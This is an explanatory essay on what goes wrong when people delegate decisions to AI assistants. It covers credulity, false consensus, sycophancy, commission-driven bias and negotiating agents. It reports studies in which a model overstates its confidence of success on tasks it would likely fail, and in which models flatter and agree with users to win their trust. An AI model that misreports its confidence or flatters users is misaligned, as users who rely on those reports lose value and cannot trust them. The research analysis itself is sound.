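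Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, add credulous receivers, who take the message literally. If the sender wants receivers to choose a number b above their own ideal, and a share α of them are credulous, the sender reports the truth plus b/α. Receivers who understand this subtract the exaggeration and learn the truth. The sender has no reason to exaggerate further, because credulous receivers already choose a higher number than the sender wants.

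Suppose an assistant recommends how much to donate, its provider would like donors to give 10 dollars above their ideal, and a quarter of donors are credulous. The assistant then exaggerates by 40 dollars. Credulous donors give 40 dollars too much and lose 1,600 each, while the others lose nothing. If half of the credulous donors learn to correct for the exaggeration, it doubles to 80 dollars. The remaining credulous donors then lose 6,400 each, and the average loss across all donors rises from 400 to 800.

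The formula assumes that the numbers have no upper limit. Ottaviani and Squintani (2006), in *Naive audience and communication bias*, study the case with an upper limit. The sender can then exaggerate fully only when the true number is low, and sends vague messages that group high numbers together. With fewer credulous receivers, the exaggeration is larger and reaches the limit at lower true numbers. Teaching people to be skeptical can therefore leave even sophisticated receivers with less information, a side effect that reducing the sender's bias does not have.

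Credulous and cursed users can respond differently to the same offer. A credulous user takes "I should handle this for you" as proof that their interests agree and expects to gain 4. A fully cursed user infers nothing from the offer and expects the average over all tasks. Both accept in the original example. If the user lost 5 instead of 3 when interests conflict, that average would be −0.5, so the fully cursed user would decline but the credulous user would still accept.

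### What it is worth to know how an agent reports

Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, calculate how much a credulous user loses when an AI agent exaggerates its chance of success. The user can do a task alone, which always works, or pay the agent a fee that is less of a burden than doing the task but risk failure. The agent knows whether its chance of success is 15% or 85%, and reports either low or high confidence. The user should delegate only if the chance is above 60%. A strategic agent earns the fee whether or not it succeeds, so its only reason not to exaggerate is that it may lose the user's trust in the next round if it fails. Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is never an equilibrium of the two-round game.

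They then gave the agent's role to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and told it the true chance of success. It reported high confidence on 98% of the tasks it would probably complete and on 56% of those it would probably fail. If both kinds of task are equally common, a task on which it reports high confidence has just under a 60% chance of success, so delegating because of that report is slightly worse than doing the task oneself.

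The model also exaggerated on real mathematics questions, where it had to estimate its own chances of being right. When the researchers asked only for an answer and a confidence level, answers given with at least 90% confidence were right 87% of the time. In the game, answers given with that much confidence were right 74% of the time.

The welfare analysis combines these measured reports with simulated users. A naive user takes each report at face value, while a sophisticated user knows how the agent reports and responds as well as possible. Across the range of agents considered, the naive user loses 68% of what an honest agent would have added. Of this loss, 71% comes from information that the reports no longer contain, which even the sophisticated user cannot recover. Knowing the agent's reporting rule would therefore recover about 20 of the 68 percentage points. The unrecoverable share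 of the loss grows from 59% when 10% of agents are honest to 95% when 90% are.

A second calculation assumes that every agent is strategic and varies the share of able agents, which get more tasks they can do. If fewer than 64% are able, the naive user would be better off with no agent. The naive user's loss falls as this share rises, from 562% of the possible gain when no agent is able, but it is still 36% when all are.

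When more than 73% of agents are able, the naive user does better than a user who knows the reporting rule but misjudges how many agents are honest or able. The user who knows the rule may stop delegating to an able agent after a failure or a report of low confidence. Arghal and colleagues prove that knowing the rule never hurts a user whose beliefs about the agents are correct. Teaching users that AI agents exaggerate may therefore hurt those who underrate what the agents can do.

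These percentages depend on the game's payoffs and on one model. Across five versions of the prompt, the model reported between 56% and 86% of probable failures with high confidence. The welfare figures use the version with the least exaggeration, but they also rest on the assumption that less able agents exaggerate as much as able ones. In a smaller test, the model exaggerated less when the prompt described it as less able. The model's behavior in the second round is also an assumption.

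### How much is known about cursedness toward AI

There is good evidence that people make this error with each other. Samuelson and Bazerman ran an experiment with the takeover game in which the company is worth 1.5 times as much to the buyer. On the scale used above, most participants offered between 50 and 75 dollars, more than even a fully cursed buyer would offer. In another experiment, 20 rounds of practice lowered the average offer only from 57 to 55 dollars. Eyster and Rabin reanalyzed a range of experiments and found that, with one exception, any χ between 0 and 0.6 fits the data better than a χ of 0. This shows that people are cursed to some degree, but not that a typical user's χ exceeds the 0.71 in the assistant example.

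*Cursed Rationalizability* (Cohen and Li, 2026) concludes that the winner's curse persists with high stakes and moderate experience, and fades only among extremely experienced bidders. Construction managers who bid for real contracts did no better in the laboratory than students. Cursed equilibrium assumes that people know how often others take each action, but anyone who has played long enough to learn this should also have noticed their own losses. The paper therefore drops the assumption. The assistant example mostly holds without it, because a fully cursed user expects to gain 0.5 from an offer however often they think offers come. Someone new to AI assistants could therefore make the same mistake.

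There is much less evidence about machines. Cohen and Li note that in Holt and Sherman's 1994 version of the takeover game, a computer with a known strategy played the seller, and buyers still made offers that were too high or too low in the direction cursedness predicts. In a 2025 experiment by Nagel and colleagues, people bid against computer players that copied their own past bids. The results are evidence against the idea that cursed bidders literally believe others ignore their own information. People seem instead to have trouble thinking through what winning would imply, and that difficulty should not depend on whether the other party is a person or an AI. But the computers in these experiments followed fixed rules and did not converse with anyone, and no company stood to profit from their choices.

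*The Confidence Game* cannot fill the gap, because its users are simulated. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) also concerns the AI's side of the exchange, with language models in the role of Crawford and Sobel's biased sender. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) does use real people, who talk to a chatbot that promotes sponsored products, covertly in some conditions and with a warning and a "Sponsored" label in one. But people may pick a sponsored product because they found the chatbot's arguments convincing, rather than because they failed to ask why it recommended that product. A direct test would keep the number and wording of an assistant's offers the same, vary only how often they come when interests conflict, and measure whether people who know the pattern accept fewer of them.

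## Trust formed from one's own values, and how slowly experience corrects it

Users form an idea of whether an assistant will act in their interest before it has made them any offer. People judge strangers largely by themselves, so honest people expect more honesty than dishonest people do. Economists have measured how strong this tendency is, how much people lose by it and how fast experience weakens it. There is less evidence about trust in AI, but some of it suggests the same tendency.

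### Two reasons to trust

The economists' main tool is the trust game. A sender receives some money and may pass part of it to an anonymous receiver. The experimenter triples whatever the sender passes on, and the receiver then decides how much to return. If the sender passes on 10 euros and the receiver returns half of the resulting 30, both are better off, but the receiver is free to keep all 30.

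Senders may pass on money because they expect to get more back. This is belief-based trust, which means relying on another party because one expects it to act in one's interest. Senders may also like or dislike trusting for reasons that have little to do with the expected return. In a summary of their research on the economics site VoxEU, Jeffrey Butler, Paola Giuliano and Luigi Guiso report that expected returns matter a great deal to senders, and that the chance of feeling cheated matters about as much as dislike of risk. Only the belief about returns can be mistaken, because preferring to lose 10 euros to bad luck rather than to a cheat is a matter of taste.

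### Judging others by oneself

Butler, Giuliano and Guiso (2012), in *Trust, Values and False Consensus*, had 124 students in Rome play the game for 3 to 12 rounds (12 in most sessions). Each round paired them with a new anonymous partner and reassigned the roles, so they could learn about the group but not about any one person. Receivers stated how much they would return for every amount they might receive. All the students also estimated what the other receivers would return on average, and earned more for accurate estimates.

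Everyone was estimating the behavior of the same group, yet the estimates varied widely. In the first three rounds, students' own trustworthiness, meaning the share they returned when they first played receiver, explained about 60% of this variation. Inferring other people's values or behavior from one's own in this way is called false consensus. Experience weakened the link but did not remove it:

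| Rounds | Extra return expected from others, for each 10 percentage points of own trustworthiness | Share of variation in beliefs explained |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 7.4 points | 59% |
| 4–6 | 5.4 points | 31% |
| 7–9 | 4.8 points | 26% |
| 10–12 | 4.5 points | 25% |

The students had little evidence to learn from. Only senders who passed on money saw what a receiver returned, so each student saw a return in about one round out of three. By the last rounds, a typical student had seen three or four returns. By a rough calculation, someone who treated their own behavior as one more observation would give it a weight of about 0.2 at that point. The students' estimated weight was 0.45, so they still relied on their own behavior about twice as much as they should have.

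The link could partly run in the other direction, since a student who expects others to return little may return little too, to avoid being the only generous one. Butler and colleagues found that students whose parents had stressed good citizenship and loyalty returned somewhat more, which suggests that values come before expectations. But this upbringing explained only about 4% of the differences in trustworthiness.

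### Cheated or left out

Trusting too much and trusting too little both cost money. In a second experiment, 122 other students played one round online with a different rule. A receiver got about 8√S euros when the sender passed on S euros, so each additional euro produced less than the one before. Senders started with 10.50 euros and paid a fee of 0.50 if they sent anything. Suppose receivers actually return half of what they get:

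| Share the sender expects back | Best amount to send, given that belief | Amount returned | Sender's final money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 euro | 4 euros | 13 euros |
| 50% | 4 euros | 8 euros | 14 euros |
| 75% | 9 euros | 12 euros | 13 euros |

Compared with the accurate sender, the distrustful one keeps 3 more euros but gets 4 fewer back, and the trusting one passes on 5 more but gets only 4 more back, so each ends up 1 euro worse off. If the sender expects a share p and the true share is q, the error costs 16(p − q)² euros. The loss grows with the square of the error, as in the charity model.

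In the experiment, students whose estimates were within 10 percentage points of the truth earned 11.79 euros on average as senders, compared with 10.24 euros for those who overestimated others and 9.93 euros for those who underestimated them. On average, both of the less accurate groups would have earned more by sending nothing and keeping their 10.50 euros.

This is the cost of wrong beliefs in general, and false consensus was only one source of them, as the correlation between students' errors and their own trustworthiness was 0.39. Errors also explained only 5 to 7% of the variation in earnings, because a sender's earnings depended heavily on which receiver they happened to meet. Carelessness probably doesn't explain the false consensus. When Butler and colleagues paid four times as much for accurate beliefs in a related experiment, the link between people's beliefs and their own trustworthiness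 became stronger.

Income follows a similar pattern. In *The Right Amount of Trust*, Butler, Giuliano and Guiso (2010) analyzed answers from 28,383 people in the European Social Survey, who rated how far one can trust others on a scale from 0 to 10. Income rose with trust up to a rating of about 8 and then fell. People with the lowest trust earned 14.5% less than those at the peak, and people with the highest trust earned 7% less. The peak came at a lower rating in countries where average trust is low, as we would expect if the best level of trust depends on how trustworthy others are.

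These figures could partly reflect the effect of income on trust, because poorer people may have been let down more often. But the survey also supports the proposed explanation for the losses among the most trusting people. Respondents reported whether banks, sellers or repairmen had cheated them in the past five years. Being cheated lowers trust, which hides how much trusting people are cheated because of their trust, so the researchers looked at immigrants, whose trust partly reflects their country of origin. First-generation immigrants from high-trust countries reported being cheated more often. This difference was gone in the second generation, so experience took a generation to correct the belief.

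### What carries over to an AI

In a trust game, a receiver who returns nothing keeps the money. An AI assistant gains nothing by giving too much to charity, so it has no such stake of its own, but its provider may be tempted to exploit users if it earns a commission. False consensus could affect trust in the provider much as it affected trust in Rome. Users who would never exploit a customer may assume that the provider wouldn't either, and so not ask why its assistant offered to help. Nobody appears to have tested this.

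Assuming that others share one's tastes affects trust differently from assuming that they share one's honesty. Every sender in a trust game wants more money back, so false consensus makes trustworthy senders too optimistic and untrustworthy ones too pessimistic. But a generous donor who expects a generous assistant and a stingy donor who expects a stingy one both expect the assistant to suit them. False consensus about tastes therefore mostly leads to too much trust, except among users who share a model's unusual leaning without knowing it.

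### Cues that suggest shared values

Once a conversation starts, users can also go by the assistant's behavior, much of which suggests shared values whether or not they exist. For example, AI models tend to agree with users and flatter them, which researchers call sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

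In one experiment reported in a 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that sided either with them or against them. Participants whose model took their side rated its morality and integrity 9% higher and its competence and reliability 8% higher, and they were 13% more willing to use it again. The comparison probably overstates the effect of flattery, because the researchers had told the other model to treat the user's actions as unjustified.

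*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) included a model with no such instructions. About 400 people discussed policy questions or got feedback on emails from one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. Participants found the version told to put accuracy before agreement less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the default. They rated the versions told to flatter users no higher than the default, which was already agreeable. On one test, the default endorsed users' stated views 72% of the time and the accurate version 55%. When users pressed them to accept wrong answers, the default was right 60% of the time and the accurate version 82%.

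People often don't notice when an AI is just agreeing with them. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants called the sycophantic model "objective" and "fair" about as often as they did the critical one. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues ran five studies with 3,075 people for *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026). Given a choice of response styles, most participants preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel most understood, not because its advice was better.

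If a user feels understood because an assistant agreed with them, that feeling is a poor reason to let it decide for them. Suppose a donor writes that 80 dollars seems about right for a charity, and the assistant calls this a thoughtful amount. The same assistant might have given 50 dollars if the donor had told it to choose. It agreed because the donor had stated a view, and people who delegate a decision often haven't formed one. The conversation therefore makes the assistant seem more responsive to the donor's tastes than it will be when it acts alone. None of these experiments asked participants to delegate anything, so we don't know how many users take agreement as a sign that the assistant would choose as they would.

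A friendly tone can have a similar effect on trust. In another experiment by Cheng and colleagues, a warm, informal style raised ratings of the AI's morality, but by less when the reply already took the user's side. The style did not change how people judged the conflict.

Users also pay attention to the reasons an AI gives. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* used a questionnaire to measure the values of 121 people, then showed them three AI advisers' replies to eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a friend's birthday party or stay home to prepare a work presentation. For people who put caring for others above achievement, one adviser recommended the party for the friend's sake. Another recommended it because keeping commitments is good for one's reputation. The third recommended staying home, arguing that caring for a friend over the long run means not overextending oneself.

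Participants most often wanted to ask the adviser that shared their reasons but recommended the opposite choice. They picked it 40% of the time, compared with 31% for the adviser that matched them on both and 29% for the one that matched only their choice. Which choice counted as theirs was based on the questionnaire rather than their own decisions, so some may have agreed with the "opposite" recommendation. When participants picked advisers for new tasks, including tasks the AI would carry out itself, they no longer reliably preferred any one adviser.

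Participants were sensible not to rely on the AI's reasons when handing over a task. The researchers had a language model write the replies, and it could defend either choice by appealing to either value. An argument that appeals to a user's values is therefore weak evidence of what the AI will choose on its own.

People may also trust an agent more because they helped set it up. In Michael Fell's *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, 12 people corrected a written description of themselves, compared their agent's answers on household energy with their own, and had the description revised when the answers were too far off. Afterwards, 10 of the 12 strongly agreed that the agent represented their preferences well. In a later survey with new scenarios, agreement between the agents' answers and their owners' ranged from almost none to complete. One scenario, which the interviews had not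 covered, was about slowing electric car charging when renewable power is scarce. Whenever an agent and its owner took opposite sides on this, the agent was in favor and the owner against.

Fell calls this process an "overtrust engine". The interviews provided only a weak test, and the overtrust may also have arisen because people tend to value things they helped make. The study had 12 participants and no comparison group that received a finished agent, so it can't show how much of the trust came from taking part. People's views on unfamiliar topics also change from day to day, which accounts for some of the mismatch. But the charging example shows how a model's default can fill a gap in a description that its owner considers accurate.

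### Why use may not correct the belief

A wrong first impression of the assistant can persist and do harm, because users who delegate rarely see what they would have chosen themselves and may draw the wrong lesson from what they do see. Suppose a donor's ideal gift is 32 dollars more than the average user's, so 82 dollars rather than 50 for a typical charity. An assistant with no bias gives 50 dollars on average over a year. If the donor takes for granted that the assistant is as generous as they are, but isn't sure how good charities usually are, they will tend to infer from the low gifts that this year's charities were poor. They may then give too little even when deciding alone.

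This donor could discover the error by studying a few of the charities. But someone who starts with the wrong assumptions may not learn the truth even from good evidence. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, study people who learn from experience but consider only wrong explanations. They prove that if these people's behavior settles down, they come to believe whichever of those explanations best fits the evidence. More evidence makes them surer of it, even if they keep experimenting.

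In one of their examples, an instructor praises students after a good performance and criticizes them after a bad one. Each performance is a matter of luck, so a bad one is usually followed by a better one whatever the instructor says. The instructor doesn't consider luck and assumes that students would repeat their last performance if nobody commented on it. On average, students improve by about 0.8 standard deviations after criticism and get worse by the same amount after praise. The instructor concludes that criticism works and praise does harm, and every new class seems to confirm it.

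A donor who checks the assistant's work can make a similar mistake. Suppose the donor studies some charities and finds that the gifts were 32 dollars too small, but never considers that the assistant might have different values. The donor's best explanation is then that the assistant judges charities badly and is typically off by 32 dollars. This belief is wrong, but it gives the donor the correct expected loss from delegating, so the donor rightly stops. The harm comes when the provider releases a model that is better at analyzing charities. The donor expects the problem to be gone and delegates again, but better analysis doesn't fix a difference in values.

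Esponda and Pouzo's result holds only if people never question their basic assumptions. A donor who finds every gift too small by the same amount might well begin to suspect a difference in generosity. The pattern would be harder to see if the gap varied from charity to charity, or if the donor checked only occasionally.

### How much people learn in practice

The 2025 prediction experiment gives some evidence on whether experience with AI reduces self-projection or improves predictions. In it, He and colleagues compared participants who used AI on at least two days a week with the rest. The slope that measures self-projection, typically about 0.4, was 0.06 lower for the frequent users. This difference could easily be due to chance, but the data are also compatible with a reduction of up to 0.16. Paying subscribers projected as strongly as everyone else. Neither they nor the frequent users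 predicted GPT-4o's choices more accurately than other participants.

This comparison can't show how any one person's beliefs change over time, and people who use AI a lot may differ from others in many ways. They may also have used it mainly for tasks such as writing and looking things up, which reveal little about how generous or patient a model is. The results therefore suggest that people learn little about a model's values from ordinary use. They don't show what people would learn from watching a model make many choices of this kind.

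People are slow to learn how accurate an AI is, even when its answers are simply right or wrong. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked with a simulated AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images, in 7,200 trials altogether. As they saw its results, they revised their estimates of its accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as much as required by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence. For example, if the evidence should have lowered an estimate from 80% to 60%, they would have lowered it to about 70%. These estimates largely determined whether they accepted the AI's answers.

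Beliefs also carried over from one task to the next. Participants who ended one task with an estimate 10 points higher started the next with one 3 to 4 points higher. Some carry-over is reasonable because the system was the same, but its accuracy differed between tasks. The experiment did not test whether good grammar also makes people think better of an AI's values.

People who learn at half speed still eventually reach an accurate view of an AI if it stays the same. Butler and colleagues suggest that false consensus might disappear given enough experience with a stable group, but they leave open whether it returns when people meet a new group. AI users often encounter new models. The six developers in Fish and colleagues' study of risk attitudes released at least 54 models in about a year and a half, and a user who has learned how cautious one model is may have to start again with its replacement.

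## Who bears the cost

If an assistant gives a charity 60 dollars when its user would have given 40, the charity gains 20 dollars at the user's expense. If it picks an investment that is too cautious for the user, the user loses and hardly anyone gains. False beliefs about an AI's values can therefore move money between people as well as waste it, and some users lose far more than others.

### Users with unusual tastes

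In the delegation model of He and colleagues, an unbiased assistant can help most users and still harm a large minority. Suppose that studying a decision is so laborious that habit is the only alternative to delegating, that tastes vary across users as much as ideal actions vary across problems, and that everyone projects with ρ = 0.4. In the charity example, where habit costs every donor 400, the model then implies the following:

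| Distance from average tastes | Share of users | What they do | Average effect of having the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 20 dollars | 68% | Delegate, correctly | Gain of 284 |
| 20 to 33 dollars | 22% | Delegate by mistake | Loss of 275 |
| More than 33 dollars | 10% | Follow habit | None |

The assistant brings users an average gain of 133, so a provider that looked only at the average would see a successful product. If users had correct beliefs, the average gain would be 194. The mistake therefore removes almost a third of the benefit, and just over a fifth of users bear the whole loss.

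He et al. found that men and women projected about equally, and that people who had used a text chatbot such as ChatGPT projected slightly more than those who hadn't. But a group whose tastes tend to be further from the average can still lose more, because more of its members will delegate by mistake even if they project no more than anyone else.

### Users who instruct their agents poorly

Users can reduce a mismatch by telling the assistant what they want, but some are much better at this than others. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to write instructions for AI agents that would haggle over a used Toyota. Without a deal, the seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000. The two sides would share a $4,000 gain if the agents agreed on a price in between, and would gain nothing if they didn't.

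Some participants each wrote one strategy for a buyer's agent and another for a seller's agent. They could run as many practice negotiations as they liked before submitting, and they earned larger bonuses if their agents did better. Other participants negotiated directly with each other under the same conditions.

Outcomes varied at least as much when agents haggled for people as when people haggled for themselves, even though the agents were built on the same model. Everyone had the same goal, so differences in taste should not have affected the results. When the researchers matched each agent with different opponents, its results depended systematically on who had written its instructions, and chance variation in the model's output was not the main reason outcomes varied. Participants' characteristics explained about 17% of the variation, and numerical representations of the instructions'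 text explained 63%. Better models made little difference.

Imas and colleagues call the ability to instruct an AI agent to serve one's own goals "machine fluency". This ability varied considerably between people. Gender and personality predicted how well someone's agent did, although the agents had no information about either, and some of these patterns were the reverse of those in human negotiations. People who negotiate well in person may therefore not do well through an agent.

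The researchers supplied the goal in this experiment. A user who delegates a donation must also say how generous they want to be, which may widen the gap between fluent and less fluent users. Self-projection could make this worse, because someone who thinks the assistant already shares their preference has little reason to state it.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) found that the choice of model mattered more than the instructions. In this experiment, Claude models bought and sold the belongings of 69 Anthropic employees, each with $100 to spend. In two of four parallel markets, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences were substantial given the median price of $12.

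Instructions to bargain hard had no clear effect. Sellers who gave them got about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from their higher asking prices. Differences in design may explain the contrast with the car experiment. Anthropic's participants answered questions for less than ten minutes, and the company built the agents' prompts from their answers, so participants' writing skill had little chance to matter. Participants in the car experiment wrote a whole strategy and could test it.

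The employees with Haiku, the weaker model, did not seem to notice their disadvantage, which came from a difference in ability rather than values. On a scale where 4 meant a deal was fair to both sides, Haiku's deals averaged 4.06 and Opus's averaged 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one of the two mixed markets and Opus in the other, 11 preferred the items and prices that Haiku got them.

### Transfers and net losses

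Suppose a poorly instructed agent sells the car for $18,500 when a better one would have got $20,000. Its user loses $1,500, and the buyer gains the same amount. But if the agent rejects every reasonable offer, the whole $4,000 gain from the sale is lost. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), on bargaining between companies and their suppliers, similarly distinguishes agents that transfer value to the other side from agents that destroy it. It also points out that automation lets companies bargain with suppliers too small to negotiate with individually, so any systematic error would be repeated across all of them.

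In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) ran over 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, using prompts from participants in a competition. Warm agents did better on all the main measures, while dominant agents were especially good at claiming value for themselves.

With donations, the transfer can be large. Three of the giving problems in the 2025 prediction experiment differed only in how much of each token reached the recipient. A user who would have given the average amount, but let GPT-4o decide, would have caused these changes:

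| What the recipient gets per token | People gave | GPT-4o gave | Extra cost to the user | Extra gain to the recipient | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 27.3 | 48.9 | 21.7 | 21.7 | 0 |
| 2 tokens | 28.9 | 64.0 | 35.1 | 70.2 | +35.1 |
| Half a token | 27.9 | 38.6 | 10.7 | 5.4 | −5.4 |

The simplest way to judge the total effect is to add up the tokens. By this measure, GPT-4o's generosity is neutral in the first problem, beneficial when gifts double and wasteful when they shrink. But the measure leaves out what the user wanted and how much either party needed the money.

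Economists could instead subtract the user's loss, as the user would judge it, from the recipient's gain. Donors who give their ideal amount already care about the recipient, so giving one dollar more hardly hurts them, while the recipient gets the full dollar. Suppose that giving 20 dollars too much is as bad for a donor as losing 10 dollars. If the loss grows with the square of the excess, giving 10 dollars too much is only as bad as losing 2.50 dollars, but giving 60 dollars too much is as bad as losing 90. Any excess below 40 dollars would then raise total welfare.

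But this argument would also justify taking a little money from every donor without asking. It may also count the recipient's welfare twice, once directly and once through the donor's concern for it. Whether delegation served the user still depends on the user's loss. Total welfare matters for other decisions, such as whether a regulator should make a generous model less generous. That change would help users partly at the expense of recipients, some of whom may be very poor.

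The transfer also depends on the model. Cook and colleagues found that Gemma 3 consistently offered nothing, which would leave recipients worse off while its users kept money they had wanted to give. When an assistant's defaults about risk and patience differ from its user's, the user's loss rarely produces a matching gain for someone else. If an assistant takes the first job offer when its user would have waited for a better one, the employer may save on wages, but much of the loss could come from a worse match between worker and job.

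### Who pays for a free assistant

Companies may pay for a user's assistant to influence it. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, call developers, platforms and advertisers "shadow principals" when an AI agent reflects their objectives as well as the user's. Users who overlook this influence can end up subsidizing those who notice it.

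Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson explained the mechanism in 2006 in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*. A company may sell a printer cheaply and make its money on expensive ink. Naive customers look only at the printer's price. Sophisticated customers foresee the cost of ink and use less of it, so they get the cheap printer without paying for it later.

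The same could happen with an assistant that earns commissions. Suppose it costs 10 dollars a month per user to run. A naive user accepts the offers the assistant recommends, which earns the provider 20 dollars in commissions but costs the user 30 dollars in worse deals. A sophisticated user spends 4 dollars' worth of effort checking the offers and avoiding the bad ones. If half of users are naive, commissions average 10 dollars per user, which covers the running cost, and competition drives the price to zero.

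| | Price | Loss from worse deals | Effort of checking | Total monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest assistant, any user | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Free assistant, naive user | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Free assistant, sophisticated user | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The free assistant costs naive users 20 dollars more than an honest one and saves sophisticated users 6 dollars. The average user is 7 dollars worse off, because naive users lose more than the provider earns and sophisticated users spend time checking.

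A competitor that pays to expose the commissions and sells an honest assistant for 10 dollars would gain nothing. Naive users who learn about the commissions can keep the free assistant and check its offers to avoid the bad ones. This costs them only 4 dollars, so they have no reason to switch.

In this example, exposing the commissions is unprofitable whenever more than 20% of users are naive. If fewer were naive, the free assistant would have to charge so much that informed users would prefer the honest one. Users who learned about the commissions would also pay 10 dollars for the honest assistant if avoiding the effort of checking were worth 12 dollars to them instead of 4. Making bad offers easier to avoid therefore helps informed users, but it can also remove a competitor's reason to inform everyone else.

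Competition normally passes the commissions on to users through lower prices. Paul Heidhues, Botond Kőszegi and Takeshi Murooka (2017), in *Inferior Products and Profitable Deception*, study what happens when prices cannot fall far enough. If 80% of users were naive, commissions would average 16 dollars, and competition would push the price to minus 6 dollars. A provider that paid people to sign up would attract many who took the money and never used the assistant. If it sets its price at zero for that reason, it makes a profit of 6 dollars per user. Exposing the commissions would then threaten its own profits as well as its rivals'.

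An assistant may also learn which users are naive. In the original example, a provider that could tell them apart would charge sophisticated users the full 10 dollars and give naive users the assistant for free. Naive users would lose as much as before, but the provider would keep the 10 dollars that had subsidized everyone else.

This account applies only when a bias makes money for the provider. If a model gives too much of its users' money to charity, the provider earns nothing from their losses that could subsidize anyone's subscription. The account also requires naive users, and nobody appears to have measured how common they are.

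If users paid directly, there would be less pressure to rely on commissions. In Project Deal, only 46% of the employees who answered said they would pay for a similar service, even though they were volunteers from an AI company who had mostly enjoyed the experiment. Stocker and Lehr suggest that transactions between agents could weaken businesses that depend on people's attention. Platforms that lose advertising revenue this way may seek payments from sellers instead. Anthropic warns that sellers could also compete for the agents' attention, which might not benefit the people the agents represent.

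### How weak the incentive to reduce bias is

Even a provider with no commissions may have little financial reason to reduce its model's bias. He and colleagues do not analyze providers, but their formula for what users expect implies that a user who foresees a share r of the bias notices roughly a share r² of the loss it causes. At r = 0.15, users notice about 2% of the loss. The estimates of r for the nine problems imply that they notice between 0.6% and 4%.

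Suppose a provider can halve its model's typical bias from 10 dollars to 5. The average loss from bias falls by 75, from 100 to 25, but users perceive a fall of only 1.69, from 2.25 to 0.56. If they pay only for benefits they perceive, the provider can recover about 2% of what the change is worth to them. It would not make the change if it cost more than that, even if users would gain far more than the cost.

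Providers are more likely to profit from personalization than from correcting a bias that affects all users. With ρ = 0.4, users perceive (1 − ρ)², or 36%, of the loss from their own unusual tastes. In this calculation, users would pay 3.60 for personalization that removes a loss of 10, but only 2.25 for the correction of a shared bias that removes a loss of 100. A provider would therefore prefer to personalize.

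When bias is profitable, misperception also allows it to grow. Suppose a provider earns the same commission on every extra dollar its assistant spends, but must lower its price to compensate users for the loss they perceive. With r = 0.15, its most profitable bias is about 44 times as large as it would be with fully informed users, so a bias of 50 cents would become 22 dollars.

These figures probably overstate the problem, since users are more likely to notice a bias of 22 dollars than one of 50 cents. Reviews, large business customers and the risk of lawsuits also give providers reasons to care about losses that individual users miss. The estimates of r come from predictions about GPT-4o, not from what people were willing to pay. Still, the calculation suggests that sales are a poor measure of how well an assistant's values fit its users.

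### People who do not delegate

Delegation also affects people who make their own decisions. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 243 people who traded colored chips in groups of three. Each color was worth different amounts to different players, and nobody knew what the chips were worth to the others. Players took turns proposing a trade, which the other two could accept or decline.

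Each group played three games, with a different kind of AI help in each. An "advisor" suggested moves, a "coach" commented on moves the player had planned, and a "delegate" made moves itself, which the player could not veto. Players could use the help or ignore it on every turn. All three versions ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

In an earlier study of the same game, groups without AI achieved about 54% of the possible gains from trading. Access to the delegate raised this share by an estimated 8 percentage points, while the advisor and the coach made little difference. Players who had access to the delegate but didn't use it for proposals earned an average of 0.218 of their group's maximum gain, compared with 0.201 for those who did use it and 0.179 for players without AI.

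Non-users may have gained because the AI proposed larger and more valuable trades, so others received better offers. But the evidence for this gain is weak. It narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.054), and correcting for tests of several groups raised the p-value to 0.16. The researchers also warn that strong bargainers may have chosen to play without AI. In games with the advisor, players accepted about as many AI-assisted offers of similar value, yet non-users did no better than people in groups without AI. The overall effect of access to the delegate is also uncertain (corrected p = 0.10).

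If delegating does help others, users who are reluctant to delegate don't take into account what others lose. When players were asked which kind of help they would want in another game, 44% chose the advisor and only 19% chose the delegate. Players who prefer to stay in control may be making the right choice for themselves while leaving their group with less to share.

The effect on others can also be negative. In Project Deal, Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a study in which weaker seller agents lost up to 14% of their profit compared with negotiations between equally capable agents. People without a strong agent may therefore lose when others have one. None of these experiments tested mistaken beliefs about values, and in the chip game the researchers told players what each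 chip was worth. An assistant that was more generous than its user wanted would presumably be better for the people it traded with.

### Why the state loses information

Governments also rely on people's own choices when they set taxes. *Welfare-Opaque Income* argues that delegation makes these choices harder to interpret. In standard theory, people work until one more hour is worth no more to them than the effort it takes. If a slightly higher tax leads someone to work an hour less, the lost hour therefore barely affects their welfare, and the government can ignore that effect. It still has to count the money it takes from the worker and the revenue it loses when they work less.

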